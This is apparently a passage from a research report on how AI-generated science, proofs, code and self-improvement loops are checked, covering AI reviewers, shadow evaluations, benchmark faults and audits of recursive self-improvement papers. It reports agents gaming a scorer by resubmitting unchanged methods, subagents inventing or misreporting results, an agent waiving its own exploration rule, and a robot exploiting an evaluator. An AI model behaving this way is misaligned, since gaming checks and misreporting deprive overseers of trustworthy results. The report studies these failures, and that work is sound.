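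Error reports can overwhelm the person who has to check them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid readers who find errors in his books. In November 2026 he stopped examining new reports until he could publish updated lists of known errors, because readers using language models were sending reports faster than he could check them. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026), most of the recent reports he sampled repeated errors that other readers had already found.

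### Is criticism easier than creation?

One argument for AI reviewers is that finding a fault is often easier than producing faultless work. A reader can point to a false step in a proof without being able to prove the theorem. Shao and colleagues add that confirming a criticism is easier than finding it, which is why their second verifier helps.

This argument supports rejection much better than approval. One real flaw is enough to reject a proof, and once a reviewer has named it, someone else can check that line. To approve the proof, the reviewer has to be confident that it has no flaws, and there is no single line that someone else could check to confirm this.

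The evidence mostly suggests that AI reviewers are more useful for finding problems than for approving work. In the cryptography preprint and Masullo's draft, AI models found specific problems that people could then examine. The 137 wrong Erdős answers, the unsound proposals and the invented papers were all false approvals. Confident working and a polished layout can make approval even less reliable by raising a reviewer's opinion without adding evidence. The Decoder reports that researchers got less biased results when they asked a model to prove or disprove a claim instead of only to prove it.

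*QED*'s 17 correct acceptances are a counterexample. Its verifier passed only 8% of what it reviewed, and experts checked every proof it passed. An AI reviewer's approval can be strong evidence if someone has measured the reviewer's accuracy on similar work. Without that measurement, its approval is weak evidence, though its objections are still useful leads.

### When another reviewer adds information

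A second reviewer helps if, among the candidates that the first has approved, it passes right ones more readily than wrong ones. The odds that a candidate is right are then multiplied by

P(second approves | right, first approved) / P(second approves | wrong, first approved)

Of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers, 63 (31.5%) were at least technically right. If a second reviewer passed 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the share of right answers among those it passed would be about 47%. If it missed every error the first reviewer missed, the share wouldn't rise.

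Averaging scores has a similar limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong panel decision is at most

exp(−Mγ² / [2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ])

where M is the number of reviewers, γ the distance between their long-run average score and the acceptance threshold, σ² the variance of one reviewer's score, and a and b the ends of the scale. The bound is loose. With scores from 1 to 10, a distance of one point and a variance of 1, it is 69% for three reviewers, although error rates in their simulations were well below the bound.

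A bigger problem is how the formula defines a wrong decision. It compares the panel with the reviewers' own long-run average but doesn't test whether that average is right. If all the reviewers overrate polished papers by two points, a larger panel will overrate them more consistently.

The proof also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which seems doubtful for three models from one company. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

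σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

With ρ = 0.5, three reviewers are worth one and a half independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real errors in a book, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the second found. If the two searched independently, the first probably found about two-thirds of all the errors, so the book has about 30. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so both reviewers missed about five.

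If both reviewers notice the same kinds of error, their lists overlap more and the estimate of total errors comes out too low. The many duplicate error reports Knuth received could therefore mean that his books have few errors left, or that his readers were all using similar AI models.

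## Observations of AI research checked by experiments and people

A reviewer can judge whether an experiment looks sound, but someone has to run it to learn the result. In machine-learning research, an AI system can run the experiment itself, often within minutes, but one run rarely settles a claim. Suppose a new training method scores 81% and the old one 80%, and repeated runs of either method have a standard deviation of 0.8 points because each run starts from different random numbers. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a 1-point gap is weak evidence that the new method is better. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces that standard deviation to 0.36 points, which would make a 1-point gap fairly convincing.

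The old method also needs as much tuning as the new one, and the gain has to appear on data that the search didn't use. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 data-science competitions, agents choose their entries by scores on data they can see. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the share of attempts earning a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points if each agent had submitted its best candidate on the hidden test. Luck accounts for some of that gap, as it does whenever someone picks the highest of several scores.

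### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

Sakana AI's AI Scientist proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a paper. The first version, in 2024, came with an automated reviewer built on GPT-4o. Sakana tested the reviewer on 500 papers that the ICLR conference had already accepted or rejected. Sakana compared the results with those of an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

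| Reviewer | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI reviewer | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| A second human committee | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Sakana called its reviewer nearly as good as people by balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. But the AI reviewer accepts bad papers more often than the committee does, which is a drawback in a loop that keeps whatever passes. If one paper in ten deserves to pass, 18% of the papers the AI reviewer accepts are good, compared with 24% for the committee. Both rows measure agreement with an earlier decision, so neither shows how often the accepted papers were correct.

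In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. He, Wang and colleagues note that people chose the starting ideas and decided which finished papers to submit. Even before allowing for that selection, one success in three papers is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

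Peer review has further weaknesses as a test of such systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. The NeurIPS experiments also suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Two unpublished research questions

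Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter check, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and had one of its authors grade the result. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One paper was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting shifts in the data fed to a certain kind of model for tables.

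For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for GPUs, and access to the open web. It did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The team fixed a bug in the software that ran the agent, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no help with the research. The original authors then rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

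The most serious complaint was that the conclusions went far beyond the evidence. The agent working on tables tried a handful of signals inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, dropped it after a weak test, and moved on to something narrower.

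A weak experiment often rejects good ideas. If it has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tries three good ideas will discard all three about half the time. The remedy is a stronger test, but the agents rarely designed one. The agent working on tables had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left.

The team had foreseen this problem and told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing. But a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, so the rule depended on self-assessment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

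Across about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. When one of the outside AI reviewers was more lenient, both agents gave its verdict too much weight. These results don't show how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

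Other checks in these runs worked. The agent studying personas compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget. The result overturned the agent's main claim, and the agent dropped it. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. The papers failed because the agents chose poor experiments and drew poor conclusions from them.

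To test whether a different model or better software could succeed, the team reran the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent improved on the earlier attempts by finding real data of the right kind, but it again ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, whereas the Opus agents had left more than half of theirs unused, so unspent money is probably not the main explanation for the failures.

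Two questions are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, correcting for a modest bias would not turn a score of 1 or 2 into an acceptance. Stronger models have since appeared, and the result is only weak evidence about them.

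### Ten alignment failures with a score

The same model did much better at a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The work comes from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent it to a separate evaluator.

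For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

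The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions. This test was fairly lenient, because a model failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 60%, a model could lose almost 6 points and still pass.

Several held-out tests guarded against overfitting:

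- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw or heard of it, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures.
- **Petri.** This auditing tool simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced such behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.
- **Larger models.** The gains on the hidden benchmark persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

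Petri is the cleanest of these tests for the chosen methods, because Chen and colleagues had already used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents improved measured behaviour on all ten failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

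The comparison with people covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 in model use over that time, plus GPUs, while a researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours cost $1,200.

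Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see a score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability test and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a method gets zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. Most researchers would want to fix such a fault after seeing the result. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many methods with few resources, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people. A fair test would let both the agents and the researchers revise their methods after seeing a score.

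Some agents tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a count that excludes any cheating it missed. In 26 of the flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a flagged attempt.

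In a small test closer to Anthropic's own products, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This raised that version's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Here the agent was optimising against Petri itself, so the score is not a held-out result.

The main difference from the shadow evaluations is that people had already defined a numerical score for each alignment failure. Testing a bad idea took half an hour of computing, and the score then showed that it had failed. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and no score could show that they had chosen badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are of this second kind. If people and AI systems miss the same systematic errors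 there, a research programme could conclude that a model is safe when it isn't, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In laboratory science, a physical test can settle a claim, but testing is slow and the measurements are noisy. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tries to speed up testing. Software picks compounds that calculations predict to be stable and proposes recipes. Robots then mix and heat the powders, and other software analyses the products. In 2023, the team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

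The analysis relies on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers of atoms and n a whole number. Each crystal structure therefore produces its own pattern of peaks. The A-Lab's software compared the measured pattern with the pattern expected for the target, and counted a success if the target seemed to make up more than half of the product.

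A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the products and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result is frequently a known material. The diffraction patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can have nearly the same strong peaks and differ mainly in some weak ones, which are easy to miss in a careless fit. The group estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also judged that automated fitting of such patterns was not yet reliable.

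Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robotics, which did run the experiments, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the materials were new.

In this case, the system came close to just confirming its own assumption, even though it ran physical experiments. The software that proposed the compounds assumed ordered structures, and the software that judged the products looked for those structures. The X-ray data could have exposed the mistake, but the system interpreted them using the same assumption. The robot work took only 17 days partly because nobody examined each X-ray pattern closely, while the published dispute took months.

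### Kosmos and the enzyme system

Edison Scientific released the AI system Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives it a data set and a broad aim, and for up to 12 hours it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers, without doing any laboratory work. It then writes a report that links each statement to code or a source. Edison asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three of these reports.

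| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the least accurate category in the study and probably the most important, since a discovery usually depends on one. Only 11 of 19 were supported, and with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If a conclusion needs one statement of each kind and their errors are independent, it is fully right only about 41% of the time, which is not apparent from the overall figure. The independent ratings are still more informative than most companies' claims about such systems, though the company arranged and published the study. The raters checked whether statements agree with existing data and papers, so a statement they accepted could still fail in a new experiment.

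In a more recent case, it is unclear who made the discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The two accounts could both be true, since "helped discover" can cover a small contribution. A laboratory test can show whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but not how much Claude worked out for itself, which depends on what it had received and when. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions whose answers were not yet public and by keeping the agents away from the original papers. In the enzyme case, a dated record of everything the researchers gave Claude would be more useful than another experiment.

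### A verifier-first standard

*RSI for Science*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes rules for such claims. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and the paper objects to the term for systems in empirical science unless outside tests govern the improvement. A check in these fields is a physical, statistical or procedural test that may be noisy, late, expensive or destructive to the sample. Under the proposed standard, a system earns credit only for changes to its reusable parts, such as its hypotheses, tools or memory, and only if the changes pass independent tests. It also has to meet four requirements:

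1. **External tests that can refute a claim.** The system can't act as its own final judge.
2. **A record of each cycle,** so that others can trace where a result came from.
3. **Measures of stability over the whole run.** One is maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak. If a system's validated score goes 60, 68, 61, 72, it has gained 12 points overall but has a drawdown of 7.
4. **An account of what the checking cost** and how much it achieved.

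The A-Lab's first claims would have had trouble meeting the first requirement, and the enzyme dispute shows the value of the second. The paper supports its position with demonstrations and examples from several sciences, including a demonstration of proxy drift, in which an easier substitute for the real test stops tracking its results. The paper offers no evidence that research groups following the standard make fewer false claims, and complete records could take a lot of work to keep and check.

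A score that is easy to produce can still be useful for deciding what to test. He, Wang and colleagues give the example of Google's AI co-scientist, which ranks biomedical hypotheses through a tournament judged by a language model. The ranking determines which hypotheses get more attention, and laboratory experiments then test some of them. The ranking saves time if the winners are right more often than the losers, but winning the tournament is not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

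### More code and less human review

When people check the work, their time can limit how fast it proceeds. The best measurements come from software development, where the usual systems record every change. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before merging.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI may not explain all of that increase. The preferred estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase by a factor of 1.46 at the level of AI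 use reached by April 2026. Two methods that compared each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

The share of changes that someone later reversed stayed about the same. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that never merged therefore rose from 9% to 15%.

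Reviewing changed much more. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that got written comments from a person rose by roughly two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The amount of careful reviewing per person seems to have stayed nearly fixed, and the company merged the extra work by reviewing less of it carefully.

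The stable rate of reversals is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But a reversal requires somebody to notice a fault, and people were reading less of the code. He and his colleagues had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are cumulative effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

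| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Code commits rose by as much as 180%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that more new apps were appearing, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

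They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs had equal weight and started at 1, output would be

[½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the AI-assisted input and H the human effort. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 gives an output of 1.24. Raising A without limit gives only 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration, but they show how a human stage can absorb nearly all of a large gain.

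### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, the agents had successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of these completed tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's figures on its research staff, reported in Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. The agents were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

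TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* later reported that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed alone rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. These are percentages of all tasks, while the September figure counts only successful ones, so they can't simply replace it. For example, if agents finish 35 tasks in 100 alone and another 40 with help, more than half of their successes still needed a person.

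Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they kept the hardest tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise without any change in ability. OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which the agents could do the engineering but lacked judgement.

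All of OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and the other results in this section differ in how independent they are.

| Result | Who measured it | Possible interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of longer tasks done alone | OpenAI | It makes the agents |
| Ten alignment failures reduced | Chen and colleagues, two of them affiliated with Anthropic | Anthropic makes the agents, though the code is public |
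| 79.4% of Kosmos statements accurate | Independent scientists | The developer arranged and published the study |
| Two research papers rejected | Authors of the original papers | They had answered the questions their own way |
| 2.09 times as many pull requests | University researchers and one independent | The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis |
| 30% more releases | Economists at MIT and Wharton | Some data came from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools |

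### Is review the bottleneck?

The two studies of developers only partly support the claim that human review holds AI back, though they are often read as proof of it. If review were the main limit, most of the gain should disappear at the review stage, but in Demirer and colleagues' data the biggest drop comes earlier. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold and commits only 2.8-fold, and developers normally commit code before a colleague reviews it. This drop may simply reflect AI tools writing longer code for the same change.

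Review could contribute to the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. But at that stage teams also test the software, decide what users want, and may release on a fixed schedule with more changes in each version. The estimated elasticity describes human effort in general, so it can't separate reviewing from these other tasks.

The company study has more direct evidence. After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They got slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. This fits a shortage of reviewers' time better than a large amount of bad code, although the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the study couldn't measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that a larger analysis, of 278,790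 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, so at least some of the extra effort there seems to have come from the code.

The company doubled its output despite a shortage of human review because it let automated reviewers take over. The shortage therefore reduced how much human checking each change received more than how many changes got through. A research laboratory could do the same with experiments or proofs, and its published output would also rise.

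*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a different pattern in open-source projects, using public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests without such traces, which suggests that AI had not overwhelmed reviewers in general. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. Contributors that the study calls fleet operators had a review rate below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

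OpenAI's intervention figure measures something different, because a person who corrects an agent halfway through a task is helping to do the work, and more reviewers at the end would not replace that help. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes needing substantial correction, so staff do spend some of their time checking, but OpenAI's percentages don't show how much.

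A company could test these explanations by giving randomly chosen teams extra reviewers for several months while every team kept the same AI tools. If the teams with extra reviewers released more working software than the other teams, review was limiting them. If they only merged pull requests sooner, something else was limiting them, perhaps deciding what is worth building.

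## Surveys and audits of the published record

To find out how often AI researchers use a good check, somebody has to read many papers and look for the same things in each. Two groups did this in 2026. Others tested the benchmarks and research systems behind such papers and found faults in a large share of the benchmark problems they examined.

### A map of 1,250 papers

For their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu first searched the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2024 to 2026 on seven topics, including self-rewarding training and automated AI research, and kept 871. They then added 379 papers on three topics that the first search had mostly missed: evaluation methods, training while a model is in use, and self-play without human data.

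| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its tools and memory | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | 340 |
| The evaluator that judges it | 318 |
| The research process | 139 |
| (Theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

Rules based on words in titles and abstracts sorted most of the papers, and one person corrected the mistakes. The counts therefore show what researchers write about, not whether their results hold. About one in seven of the added papers was off topic but stayed in the counts. Since 74% of the papers date from 2026, researchers have tried to replicate few of them.

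The main finding of Chen, Wang and Qu's survey is that demonstrated self-improvement is greater where the check on a system's output is stronger. They rank proof checkers as the strongest check, followed by tests and other results of running code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely on checks from the top two levels. Systems that write whole research papers depend on judgements of novelty and importance, and their results are much less reliable.

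Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". They had no common scale for improvement across the papers. Strong checks are also most common in mathematics and programming, where models have plenty of training material, so the checks may not fully explain the improvement. Improvement is easier to demonstrate when there is a good check, so a survey might miss a system that became better at choosing research questions.

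Some of the evidence for the ranking is weak too. The survey treats the Mirror Loop study as a measurement of the ranking's lowest level, but the study mainly measured how much the text changed. A strong check is also not always enough. In one series of training runs on code, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward was a genuine pass-or-fail test.

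### Four ways for a loop to fail

One of the four failures the survey describes is the *self-confirming loop*, in which a model reinforces its own errors because the generator and evaluator share weights. For example, if a model gets more reward for answers it is confident about, training strengthens its most confident mistakes.

The second failure is model collapse. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that loops without any outside information degrade, but that practical systems can usually add some. Nobody has established the minimum amount needed to prevent the degradation.

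The tasks can also lose diversity. When a model writes its own practice problems, it may settle on a narrow range that reliably earns reward, leaving little for the model that solves them to learn. This can happen even if every answer is checked correctly.

The fourth failure, which the survey calls *frame lock-in*, is fixation on a question that is no longer worth asking. The other three show up in numbers the loop already records, such as the variety of its outputs. A fixated loop can still have accurate checks, varied candidates and steady progress, so detecting the problem requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own.

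The evidence for fixation is thin. In one study, agents found the right answer in a physics simulation but defended a mechanism that their own data contradicted. In another, records of earlier failures helped agents work faster but could also stop a capable agent from trying a different approach. Neither result shows an agent pursuing an outdated question. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest testing this more directly by giving systems deliberately outdated objectives and scoring whether they notice, but they knew of no benchmark that does so.

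A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention and placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, the system detected that its development score was rising while its external score was not, and it began to count a high development score against a candidate. The survey treats this as the first sign in practice that a loop can escape its own errors. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the system used the leaderboard inside its loop. The final ranking is therefore not a held-out result, and the episode is better evidence for the value of an outside score than for a system's ability to correct itself without one.

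### Auditing the product and the process

Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked whether papers on recursive self-improvement test for recursion. The claim that the final system is better is a *product* claim. Recursion also involves *process* claims, such as that gains build up over rounds or that the system gets better at producing improvements.

One survey searched arXiv for papers submitted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173. After it excluded surveys, theory, proposals and papers that never ran a loop of their own, 114 remained, of which 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The survey recorded 30 items from the full text of each paper, including its claims, the score that guided the loop and the tests run afterwards.

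| Claim | Evidence it needs | Papers that report such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains accumulate | Separate tests across rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two complete runs, with a separate test of each | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improvement procedure is better | Old and new procedures run from the same starting system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |

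The count of product tests rises to 81 of 90 if it includes papers that only partly separate the test from development or don't explain the separation. The audit also defines a fifth claim, that improvements in the procedure grow over time, but doesn't count the evidence for it.

The development score alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a loop scores its starting system and 99 proposals, none of which is really better, and accepts each proposal that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest yet, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

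1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

A paper could show a rising curve with four accepted improvements even though nothing improved. If all candidates are scored on the same test items, the errors are correlated and the number of accepted improvements may be different.

New tasks don't solve the problem if the judge has the same bias. The audit cites an experiment in which a model's judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

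Researchers can compare two versions of an improvement procedure by running both from identical copies of one system. Suppose instead that the first version raises a system's score from 60 to 62, and a later version then raises it from 62 to 70. The later version may be better, or the system that scored 62 may have been easier to improve. More rounds of this kind can't separate these explanations, because each version works on a different system.

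MetaRSI, one of the four systems with such a test, gained 7.2 points with its updated procedure and 4.9 with the original. In STOP, another of the four, the updated procedure helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Of the 26 papers that claimed a better procedure, 23 ran some related comparison. Seven of these compared a full run in which the procedure could change with one in which it stayed fixed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper did. This is a good test of whether allowing changes helps overall, but it doesn't show that the later procedure would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

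### The evidence grades

The audit also gives each paper a grade from E0 to E4.

| Grade | What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No quantitative evaluation of the change | 2 |
| E1 | A gain on the development tasks only | 7 |
| E2 | A product test at least partly separate from development | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus separate tests across rounds or of repeated runs | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus a comparison involving the improvement procedure, with equal budgets | 13 |

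By these grades, half of the papers test the process in some way. A grade records which tests the authors ran, so a loop that failed every test could still get E4. Several kinds of comparison also qualify for E4. Eleven of the papers that claimed a better procedure reached E4, but only four ran the old and new procedures from the same starting point with equal budgets.

The counts contain errors. An AI assistant did the first round of coding. A human then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were whose. The third reader sided with the human 174 times, so the assistant was wrong on about 19% of the sampled items.

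Those errors probably make the papers look better than they are. In the checked sample, ten of the 22 papers (45%) that called their own system recursive self-improvement had a fully held-out test. Among the other 68, where nobody checked the assistant's answer on this item, the figure was about 65%. The true share is probably below the reported 60%, but 22 papers are too few to say by how much. The count of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder reviewed all the comparisons of improvement procedures.

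A search for one phrase also misses similar work under other names, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same coding to 20 well-known systems, only two of which were in the search results. Five reported separate tests of repeated runs. Eight claimed a better improvement procedure, but only STOP compared the old and new versions from the same starting point. The lack of such tests doesn't seem to be limited to papers that use the phrase.

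Of the 114 papers, 24 contain results in which a development gain carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. A robotics loop accepted changes that had passed several tests, yet never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator checked whether the robot had come within a sphere around its goal, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its coding score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks used in its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks.

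These 24 papers can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most of the other papers didn't report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal a difference, and because in six of the 24 the problem affected a rival method or a rejected candidate.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Even a fully held-out test can give the wrong result. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a set of 500 problems selected from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the release, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained.

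OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task. The remaining seven had other faults.

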